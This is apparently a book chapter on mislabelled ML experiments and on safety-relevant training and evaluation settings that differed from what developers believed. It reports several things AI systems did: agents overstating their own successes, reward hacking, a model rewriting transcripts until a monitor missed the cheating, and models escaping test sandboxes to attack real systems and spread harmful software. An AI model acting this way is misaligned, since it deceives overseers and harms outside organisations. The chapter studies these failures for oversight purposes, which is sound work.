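Verma's NVFP4 run used a different 4-bit format from the one in its label. Verma planned the experiment, called Q1, to test a published claim that storing a model's weights in 4 bits makes it possible to train a 32-billion-weight model on a single H100. The H100 does not support NVFP4, which would have cancelled the memory saving, so the run used NF4, a 4-bit format that works on that chip. The results still went into files whose names begin with `q1_nvfp4`.

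Verma now says that NVFP4 "was never executed" and that readers should treat Q1 as a stand-in that used NF4. In the formula, p was zero for NVFP4, but the comparison measured the effect of NF4 instead of giving zero times D. This kind of mislabelling is harder to suspect than a missing component, because the run does use 4-bit weights and behaves as a 4-bit run should.

Verma compared the NF4 run with a 16-bit run on five tests and reports no significant difference on any of them. On the hardest test, 30 competition mathematics problems that the models answered after extended reasoning, NF4 averaged 52.5% over four seeds and the 16-bit version 50.0%. A reader who trusted the file names would conclude that NVFP4 does not reduce quality, although no NVFP4 run existed.

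Even for NF4, the evidence of equal quality is weak. The standard deviations across seeds were 2.9 and 8.5 points, so the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The data are compatible with a sizeable advantage for either format. An earlier draft, based on one seed, reported a 6.7-point advantage for the 16-bit version, but Verma withdrew that claim.

This account is one author's record of their own runs. It is believable partly because the author is admitting a mistake, and Verma afterwards added fields for the number format to the template for run records. But the account gives the planned size of the 4-bit model as about 5 gigabytes, whereas 32 billion weights at 4 bits each need 16 gigabytes. A table of computing costs elsewhere in the book also still lists a 32-billion-weight run in NVFP4 with 300 steps and 28 hours on one H100, though a note underneath explains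 that nobody ran it.

### Clipping on only one of the processors

A fault in the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, reportedly affected which parts of the model had their gradients clipped. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, lists a clipping threshold of 1.0, and nothing suggests that this number was wrong.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in BLOOM's training. The model was too large for one GPU, so the training software split most layers across several. Each GPU kept a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. Because of the bug, DeepSpeed, the library that handled the updates, clipped the gradients for these layers on the first GPU only. Whenever clipping took effect, the first copy received a smaller gradient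 than the others, and the copies diverged.

The commit message for a later DeepSpeed change fits this account. Among many other fixes, it lists "Also clip all tp rank parameters", where "tp rank" means one GPU's position in the group that shares the split layers.

The program raised no error, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. The damage would have become obvious when somebody merged the GPUs' parts into a single file, a necessary step before using the model, because the copies of the same layer no longer matched. The developers found the problem earlier, while investigating something else, after it had gone unnoticed for ten days of a training run that took three and a half months on 384 GPUs. How long the repair took is uncertain. The paper gives twelve days for diagnosis and repair in one passage, and nine days for merging the weights and limiting the damage in another. In their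 conference slides, Jiang and colleagues give four days for diagnosis and repair.

The same researchers reproduced this kind of fault in a small language model trained on eight GPUs. Merging the diverged copies raised the loss on held-out test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The experiment doesn't show how much quality BLOOM itself lost.

Clipping on only some GPUs caused a harm that neither full clipping nor no clipping would have caused. In either of those cases, all the copies would have received the same gradient and stayed identical. The simple formula would have been misleading here, because it would place a partly clipped run somewhere between a clipped run and an unclipped one. An engineer who checked only the first GPU would also have missed the problem, because clipping worked correctly there.

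### Differences that the label leaves out

A label can be true and still mislead if the two groups differ in more than the component it names. When the effects of several components simply add up, the expected difference becomes

(p − q)D + (p₁ − q₁)D₁ + (p₂ − q₂)D₂ + …

with one term for each further component. Suppose the named component is worth 1 point, and an unnamed detail that only the "with" program contains is worth 3. The measured difference is 4 points, and the label gives all of it to the named component. Unlike the wrong labels in the table, this fault can exaggerate an effect.

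Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used method of training by reward. Its defining mechanism is clipping, which is unrelated to gradient clipping and removes the incentive to change the model's choices too far in one update. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, an older method, and found that much of PPO's advantage came from code-level details, such as how the program scaled rewards, rather than from clipping. The runs labelled "PPO" did use PPO, but it was a mistake to read the label as a complete list of the differences from TRPO.

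Verma describes a case of this kind from their own work. A model with 14 billion weights, training on hard programming tasks, collapsed within 30 steps and gave nearly identical answers about four tokens long. For the next run, Verma changed the clipping rule and added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, and the collapse did not recur. Because Verma made both changes at once, we cannot tell which one helped, and Verma calls the second run a bundle of fixes rather than a controlled experiment. If the run had been labelled only "with KL penalty", later readers might have credited the penalty with the entire recovery.

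### How often it happens

Researchers have counted silent faults in several ways, but none of the counts is a rate of wrong labels in published work.

Tambon and colleagues' study of Keras bugs is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers one library as it was in 2021 and earlier. Three of the researchers independently judged each of the 1,168 reports. All three accepted 57 reports, and two accepted another 38, of which 26 were kept after discussion. The researchers then removed three duplicates, two user mistakes and one unresolved report, leaving 77, or 6.6% of the original 1,168.

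Other samples give very different shares of silent faults. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four machine-learning frameworks, 24.3% of which produced incorrect results without a crash. In their own scan, the silent share was 52%. Much of this spread probably comes from how each group looked for faults. Bug reports depend on users noticing a problem, and users are least likely to notice silent faults. Amazon's system searched for faults by comparing each part of a run with a trusted reference.

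Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and industrial accounts before building TrainCheck, a tool for detecting such errors. They traced 32% to the user's own code and another 32% to the training framework. The rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other causes. A component can therefore be disabled even when the experimenter has made no mistake. But the researchers chose only well-documented errors with a known cause, so the percentages may not hold for unexplained errors.

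In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The agents received the paper, any released code, data and weights, and a budget of computing time. They also received the number to aim for, but had to work out from the paper which configuration produces it. Each agent had one attempt at each paper, for 400 attempts in all.

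A second language model audited the logs and outputs and confirmed 73 reproductions. To explain the failures, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and categorize the attempts. It placed 46 attempts (11.5%) under "Wrong experiment" and another 38 under measuring the wrong item among the files the authors had published. Wrong experiments were more common where the authors had released no code: 24 of 132 attempts, against 22 of the other 268.

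The agents' own reports were poor labels. They claimed success in 128 attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. Labeling the runs by these reports would therefore have overstated MiniMax-M2.7's successes and understated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The auditor can also be wrong, although it agreed fairly well with human graders who scored the same runs without seeing its verdicts.

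These figures cover only four agents, and the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The agents were also trying to repeat somebody else's work. An author who designed an experiment is more likely to know which one was run than an agent reconstructing it from a paper, so the 11.5% figure is weak evidence of how often authors are wrong about their own runs.

*RECLAIM* reports that for 7 of its 100 papers, the released model card (a short description published with a model) or configuration file gives a different setting from the paper. At least one of the two must be wrong about the reported run, unless the authors changed the setting before release. *RECLAIM* mentions these cases while explaining why agents measured the wrong thing, and does not present them as the result of a systematic search. Even when a paper and a configuration file agree, both can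 differ from what the program did.

Another 76 attempts followed the paper's method faithfully and still missed the reported number. The cause could be chance differences between seeds or hardware, mistakes by the agent, or an error in the paper, such as a setting that never took effect in the original run. The researchers say they cannot separate the agents' errors from chance without human reproductions on the same machines, which they did not attempt because of the effort involved.

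Measuring how often this happens would require a random sample of published runs with logs detailed enough to show what each program applied. Collections of known faults cannot replace such a sample because they include only the faults that somebody noticed. They probably miss many disabled components, since researchers who find no effect in an ablation have little reason to check whether the component was disabled.

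## Safety-relevant settings that were not as stated

In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed some of their own runs and found *safety-relevant settings* that differed from what people at the companies had believed. A setting is safety-relevant if a claim about a model's safety depends on its value.

Testing two claims can require opposite values of the same setting. For example, a product may include misuse classifiers, which are programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests. A company should test with the classifiers on to show that its product won't help hackers, but it has to turn them off to find out what the model itself could do for a hacker.

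| Setting | Claim that depends on it | Possible result if the setting is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Graders see only the answer | Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal what it is trying to do | Training has taught the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader |
| The test environment has no internet access | The test cannot harm outsiders | The model attacks real systems |
| Classifiers are off | The score shows what the model can do | The score is too low |
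| The tested model is the released one | The results describe the product | The results describe a different model |

The last row is easy to get wrong because a developer usually has several versions of a model at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes snapshots saved during training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. The results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless Anthropic states otherwise. The stated exceptions are some analyses of dangerous capabilities, which use the helpful-only version, and some accounts of bad behaviour, which concern earlier snapshots.

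"Without safeguards" can mean that a model ran without external controls, or that it lacked safety training as well. In the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026, Anthropic ran its models without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. A reader who saw only the entry "safeguards: off" could not tell whether the model had been trained to refuse.

### How grading can change the reasoning

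Developers want to read a model's chain of thought because it may reveal bad behaviour that is not visible in the answer. OpenAI uses the word *monitorability* for a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

This doesn't require the model's reasoning text to be complete. In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete, but makes the weaker claim that a model can do only limited reasoning about a subject it leaves out. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through what it writes. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning about mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them as well as before. This suggests that the exact wording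 didn't hold a hidden code, at least in mathematics.

Grading the reasoning can undermine even the weaker claim. Suppose a model in GRPO training attempts a programming task four times and cheats each time by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Its chain of thought mentions the cheating in two of the four attempts. A grader that sees only the code gives all four attempts 10 points. All four scores equal the average, so this group does not push the model in any direction.

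If the grader also reads the reasoning and takes off 2 points for each admission of cheating, the scores are 10, 10, 8 and 8, with an average of 9. GRPO then shifts the model towards the two attempts without an admission and away from the two with one, although all four cheated. An honest solution in the group would also have scored 10 and been reinforced. But the grader scores honest solutions no higher than unadmitted cheating, so the model may learn either.

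Rewards can do the same damage as penalties. If a grader gives higher scores to reasoning that looks careful, the model learns to write such reasoning, whether or not it has much to do with the answer. This can happen even when the grader is not instructed to judge the reasoning, because a confident argument may sway a grader that is asked only whether the answer is correct. Anthropic's list of known tricks for gaining reward includes one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it.

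Anthropic also tested how much repeated feedback helps a model avoid detection. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts in which a model had gained reward by cheating, to make its training monitor less likely to detect the cheating. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every trick often enough to rate it a severe issue. After up to ten rounds, with five variants per round and the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% of the tricks fell below that threshold. The experiment used prompting rather than training, so it is only an analogy for what a grader's feedback does to a model. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor, but that holds only if no reward in training draws on the monitor's output, which is another safety-relevant setting.

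Settings that have nothing to do with graders may also affect a model's reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told language models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during training. In a small set of follow-up experiments, the researchers linked the KL penalty to reasoning that misrepresents what the model does. If this preliminary result holds up, checking whether training distorted a model's reasoning will require the penalty's coefficient, β, as well as a list of what the graders saw.

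### Reasoning that reached Anthropic's graders

Anthropic's risk update states that the company does not train against any monitoring of chains of thought, and then gives two exceptions. First, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and some of those transcripts had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Second, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in a number of training environments (sets of tasks with the programs that score them).

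According to Anthropic, the error affected about 8% of the episodes in reinforcement learning (training by reward, of which GRPO is one method). The affected areas were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Anthropic acknowledges this would have put some pressure on the reasoning, but does not know whether the effect was significant.

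The 8% figure is an average across all areas, but the error occurred in only three, so the share of exposed episodes in those three must have been higher, possibly much higher. A check of the model's reasoning on ordinary programming tasks could therefore miss an effect that shows up in office work. An obvious next test, which a reader suggested in a comment on one discussion of the incident, would be to compare the model's ability to control its chain of thought in exposed and unexposed areas.

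Anthropic's published test results on Mythos Preview's ability to hide things are mixed. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task during its main task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a modest but notable change. On a similar test that Anthropic has not released, Mythos Preview did about as well as Claude Opus. In another test, an investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation. No recent model reliably kept the password secret, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

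None of these tests can show what effect the error had. Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors in many ways, so the rise on SHADE-Arena could have other causes. Opus 4.6 is also a poor baseline, because the same error affected its training and Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A proper comparison would need a second Mythos Preview, trained in the same way but with the reasoning hidden from the reward code.

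Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had its reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes, but the risk update gives no percentage for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later wrote that the 8% figure applied to all three models.

Opus 4.6's training also had a separate, earlier error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports that the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood considers an effect on behaviour plausible despite the small share, because the last part of training can be especially influential.

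Redwood lists a third case, Claude Opus 4, in which graders also had access to the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. The Opus 4.6 runs departed from a policy, so someone could have found the error by comparing the runs with the policy. For Opus 4 there was no clear policy to compare with, so even a perfect record of what the graders received would not have revealed an error. It would only have let people check later whether the graders had access to the reasoning.

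Four months after the risk update, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more detail on the cause of the leak, which the company had traced to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. It also found other problems that had built up in messy code. Staff were producing environments faster than the company's review system could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around an agreed specification, and added technical barriers to keep reasoning away from the reward code. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults of all kinds, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

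Anthropic says it works hard to avoid training on the chain of thought because this may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It also admits that its new process is imperfect, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

The same post describes a fault that Anthropic caught much sooner. In February, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to tailor its work to its graders, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Those notes were visible in the transcripts. A transcript looks the same whether or not the reward code received the chain of thought, so finding the leak required checking the reward code's inputs.

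### OpenAI's scan and the dispute over harm

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders receive chains of thought, ran it over past training runs, and found that they had received them during the training of several released models. Staff then wrote *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and shared a draft with Redwood Research, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

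The graders were language models that read a transcript and gave it a score, which fed into the reward. According to OpenAI's report, which Redwood quotes, the grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. Redwood could not tell from the report whether this meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of one portion of it.

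OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done no substantial damage to monitorability. It found no easily measurable difference between the scores of graders that could see the reasoning and those of graders that could not. It also found that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

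In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained models with graders that could see the reasoning. This training was not enough to change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. In all but one of these experiments, graders saw the reasoning in more samples than they had for any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It accepts that the evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern that news of the exposure would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The remaining doubt is about small effects and comes from the limits of each measurement.

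The comparison of graders, for example, is not very sensitive. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with those that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood suggests that two such graders without access might disagree 3% of the time for no interesting reason, so an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go undetected. If the whole training run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of the 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the reasoning influenced the reward. Redwood considers it plausible that this is more than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability.

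The monitorability score has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a change confined to one rare topic. In a scenario Redwood describes, the model admits to a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the exposed trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those. Over time the model would learn not to mention the goal, but its reasoning on everything else would stay the same, and so would the score. The affected share of training would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's text gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high and makes the training signal in this scenario look stronger than it would be.

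Redwood considers such a loss of evidence plausible but unlikely, and tentatively puts its probability at 3%. Even then, it expects that the model's reasoning would usually still reveal harmful behavior as it happened. But the company would have lost an early warning that the model had bad goals. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

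Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI has published the code for its monitorability metric and some of the tests behind it, but not the tests that rely on private or restricted data. The total amount of reinforcement learning, which determines how many tokens 1.5% represents, is commercially sensitive. Redwood says the evidence looks very reasonable to a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but would not convince one who suspects the company of selective reporting.

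Accidental grading is only one possible source of unreliable reasoning. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on habits of concealment. At Anthropic, this chain of training goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model that learns to give polished answers may also start to write polished reasoning, even if no grader ever reads that reasoning. Redwood thinks either effect could well be larger than that of OpenAI's accident, and warns against focusing too much on the accident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents at Anthropic are not the main reason.

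Redwood considers the measured harm the smaller part of the problem. Its post on Anthropic argues that the company trained several models differently from how it intended and failed to notice. If a developer can't be confident that training went as planned, its safety assessments also become unreliable, because they assume, for example, that the tests were kept out of training. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies hand more of the development work to AI systems, and more dangerous as the models improve. It estimates that a person inspecting a sample of what the reward code received could have found this fault in a few hours.

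Redwood says that this estimate is speculation, since it can't see Anthropic's internal workings. It also concedes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on the chain of thought, and that Anthropic probably takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it. So the incidents are weaker evidence about Anthropic's other settings than you might expect from their number. But the argument about process does not depend on how much monitorability the models lost, because even if they lost none, people at Anthropic held a false belief about their training runs throughout the development of three models.

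Such a setting is hard to judge from outside. For example, Redwood's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its graders from seeing the reasoning, partly because OpenAI's models were so willing to describe their bad intentions. OpenAI's scan later showed that some of its graders had seen the reasoning. The frank chains of thought were real, but they were poor evidence about the setting. A company that never runs such a scan will have no incidents to report, so the number of disclosed incidents is a bad measure of which developer is more careful.

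### Isolated test environments with an open connection

The evaluation cases of 2026 involved a simpler setting, whether a test environment could reach the internet. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the TRL library. In response, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have had no access to it.

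Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, out of 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. All involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security-testing company, had provided the environments. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

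In each case the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. Like the label "with KL penalty", the prompt contained a description of a setting, which the model also read. When the model came across real systems, it had already been told that none were within reach. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still makes sense if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false claim may lead the model to misjudge what it sees.

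Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For most tests, it had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, and only after the tests. It now wants its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that the retrospective review in July had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that the problem had existed for about six months before anyone noticed it.

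Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. As a result, the figure of 141,006 omitted some runs that should have been counted. After the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much broader search. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It is much better evidence than the first search, though it still depends on a model to recognise incidents.

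### Irregular's account of a common cause

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in early August that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ComplexDiscovery dates OpenAI's disclosure to 4 August. Google was the last of the four companies to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified all four in late July.

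Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all these disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, in which the model plays a malicious employee who tries to get at a company's data. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the addresses of the practice machines on Irregular's own network. In most runs the model stayed on that network, but in a few it went to the real website, which it could reach because internet access was on.

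A single cause would explain why four companies reported similar failures within weeks of each other. Anyone who counted the disclosures as independent would then overestimate how often test environments go wrong and underestimate how much the companies depended on one supplier. But Irregular's account doesn't fully match Anthropic's, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Only one of these involved a company name that turned out to be real, so the three incidents could have an open connection in common but not a coincidence of names. Irregular concentrates on the incident with the shared name and says less about the others.

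It is also unclear what kind of mistake left the connection open. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between the two companies. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, describes "a misunderstanding due to an error" and says that, as a result, the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Somebody may have forgotten to switch on a barrier that both companies wanted, or the companies may have understood the intended setting differently. The second possibility would resemble the confusion over Opus 4. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and agree it with the customer, which would help in either case.

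Irregular reported that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be used to check the other. More importantly, both count only the runs in which a model used the connection to attack something. The number of runs in which the connection was open could be far larger. If it was open in every run of a scenario, the statement "no internet access" was false for all of them, including the thousands in which the model never tried to leave the simulation.

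The distinction matters to customers who want to know whether their results are sound. A model with internet access can look things up, so its score may not measure what it could do in isolation, even if the model harmed nobody. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a testing company could say, months later, which customers' runs had used a faulty configuration.

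### Misconfiguration and escape

In the Hugging Face incident, a barrier was in place. OpenAI (2026) states that its test environment gave the models no direct internet access. The models got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and passes them to other machines. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the models circumvented controls meant to isolate them.

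Trying to open an outside connection before the test would probably have revealed the fault in Irregular's setup within seconds. The same check could have passed in OpenAI's environment, because no direct connection existed. An entry reading "direct internet access: none" would have been correct there, and the setting was in force when the run began. But the broader claim that nothing inside could reach the outside would have been true only if no program on the boundary had a flaw the model could exploit, which a list of settings cannot establish.

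Confusing a missing barrier with a defeated one leads to wrong conclusions about the models. Counting the Irregular cases as escapes credits those models with breaking through a barrier that was not there. Treating the Hugging Face case as a configuration error hides the fact that models defeated a working barrier. In a third case, which fits neither description, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

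A wrong setting does not fully explain what the models did. In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. By then it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that the internet was real, it acknowledged more often that it might do harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

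Anthropic then built simulated exercises that resembled the incidents. In one, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. The results still suggest that a sealed network would have prevented the damage in the original incidents but would not have removed the behaviour that caused it.

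The company also ran its monitors on the transcripts of the three July incidents to see which they would have caught. Its new monitors for live tests, which can block an action before it happens, reliably detect this kind of behaviour. Another set of monitors reads the chain of thought after a run has finished. These caught two of the incidents but missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

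## What a run record contains and how tools capture it

A testing company can identify which past runs used a faulty configuration only if a person or program recorded each run's configuration at the time. A *run record*, also called a manifest, is a machine-readable file that lists the code, data, environment and settings that produced one run's result. The methods section of a paper includes some of the same information, but researchers often write it weeks later, from notes and memory.

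Verma's template for run records is a useful example because it grew out of mistakes. Verma attaches a record to every saved model and reported number, and justifies the fields by citing errors they would have exposed. The template has some gaps.

### Fields and the errors they expose

A record usually identifies the code by its *commit*, the identifier that Git gives to a saved version. The commit doesn't match the code that ran if somebody edits a file and starts the run without committing the edit. Suppose the committed script sets β to 0.04 and a researcher changes it to zero for a quick test. The record then points to a script with a KL penalty, although the run had none. To avoid this, the program has to store the uncommitted changes, or at least note that there were some. Verma's template identifies the evaluation script but has no field for the training code, so a record based on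 it would not reveal this error.

The record needs more than a dataset's name, because the owner can change the contents and keep the name. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the program filters the data before training, the record needs to cover the filter too, and Verma's template includes a hash for it. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of methods for detecting machine-written Russian text, shows how preparation can change a dataset. Fixing a fault in the text extraction left 34 documents below the minimum length, which reduced the collection from 1,916 documents to 1,882. Planning documents from before the fix still give the old number, so a reader who finds both numbers needs to know which version of the preparation each one belongs to.

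A run record should contain the resolved configuration, including defaults nobody typed. A script that doesn't set β applies a penalty under TRL 0.14.0 but not under 0.22.1, and a record of only the typed values would look the same for both.

Some settings can't be recorded as a single number. For example, the KL line in Verma's template reads `placement: reward, estimator: k1, coef: 1e-3`. The estimator is the formula for the divergence at a single token. The formula given earlier for GRPO, r − ln r − 1, is known as k3, and k1 is −ln r. When r is 0.5, k3 gives 0.19 and k1 gives 0.69, so with β at 0.04 the deduction is 0.008 with k3 and 0.028 with k1. The two formulas estimate the same divergence when averaged over many tokens sampled from the model, but they can differ a great deal at individual tokens, where k1 can even be negative.

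An algorithm's name doesn't specify all of its settings. For example, two runs labeled "GRPO" can average the loss differently, a choice covered by Verma's field `loss_agg_mode`. Suppose each token in a 10-token answer has a loss of 1 and each token in a 90-token answer has a loss of 0. Averaging over all 100 tokens gives 0.1, while averaging within each answer and then over the two answers gives 0.5. Long answers count for more when the program averages over all tokens.

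Two more hashes cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the prompt template, which wraps each question in the markers that the model's input format requires. Verma hashes the template after the program has filled it in, because two programs can start from the same template and still produce different text. If the tokenizer or the filled-in template differs between training and evaluation, the model is tested on an unfamiliar format and may score badly for a reason unrelated to what it learned. Comparing the hashes at launch takes almost no time and can catch a mismatch before it wastes a run.

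Library versions deserve more attention than they get. In a second book, *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 machine-learning papers whose experiments ran language models locally. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine, the program that runs the model and generates its text. Pape and colleagues also changed the engine while keeping the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines, and the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. The choice of engine can therefore affect safety, although few people would expect it to. A record should give the engine's exact version. Entries such as `verl: 0.5.x` in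 Verma's first template are too vague, because the x could stand for any of several releases.

Seeds are easy to record but control less than people often assume. Kirichenko generated 1,079 texts with four commercial or hosted models, using a fixed seed that determined the order of the requests but did not affect the models' output. Even on a researcher's own machine, a seed doesn't prevent differences caused by the order of arithmetic operations. Verma points out that a model that always picks the most probable next token can still produce different text when the engine processes a request alongside others.

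The last fields concern the evaluation, where a single setting can affect the score more than everything done in training. Verma tested one model on GSM8K with limits of 8 and 1,024 tokens per answer. Accuracy was 0.08% with the lower limit, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% with the higher one. Verma also scored a fixed set of answers using three different rules for picking out the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A hash of the evaluation script would reveal a change of rule, and the file of raw answers would allow rescoring. Verma learned to keep that file after an evaluation error produced a score of 0.470, which was later corrected to 0.173.

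### A record for a run with a KL penalty

The following record describes the earlier example in which β came from five sources. The values are invented and the hashes are shortened. `sha256` is a common method for computing a hash.

```yaml
run_id: math-0417
label: with KL penalty
revision: 1
status: valid
code:
  commit: 9f3c1e7
  uncommitted_changes: beta_schedule.patch
data:
  file_sha256: c80a41...
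  filter_sha256: 2be97d...
text_format:
  tokenizer_sha256: 7d02f5...
  filled_template_sha256: e41b08...
environment:
  libraries: {trl: 0.22.1, torch: 2.7.1}
  hardware: 8 x H100-80GB
kl:
  placement: objective
  estimator: k3
  coefficient:
    library_default: 0.0
    config_file: 0.04
    command_line: 0.001
    environment_variable: 0
    resolved: 0
    applied:
      - {steps: 0-999, value: 0}
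      - {steps: 1000-2999, value: 0.01}
seeds: {data_order: 11, answer_sampling: 12}
evaluation:
  script_sha256: 5a6cc3...
  max_new_tokens: 1024
  raw_results_sha256: 91d7e0...
```

A full record would also contain the other 140 or so resolved parameters. Even this short one shows that the label is only partly right, since the run had no KL penalty for the first third of its steps. The record also shows that the leftover environment variable set β to zero and that lines in the uncommitted patch raised it at step 1,000. Someone who had only the commit couldn't explain the change from the code.

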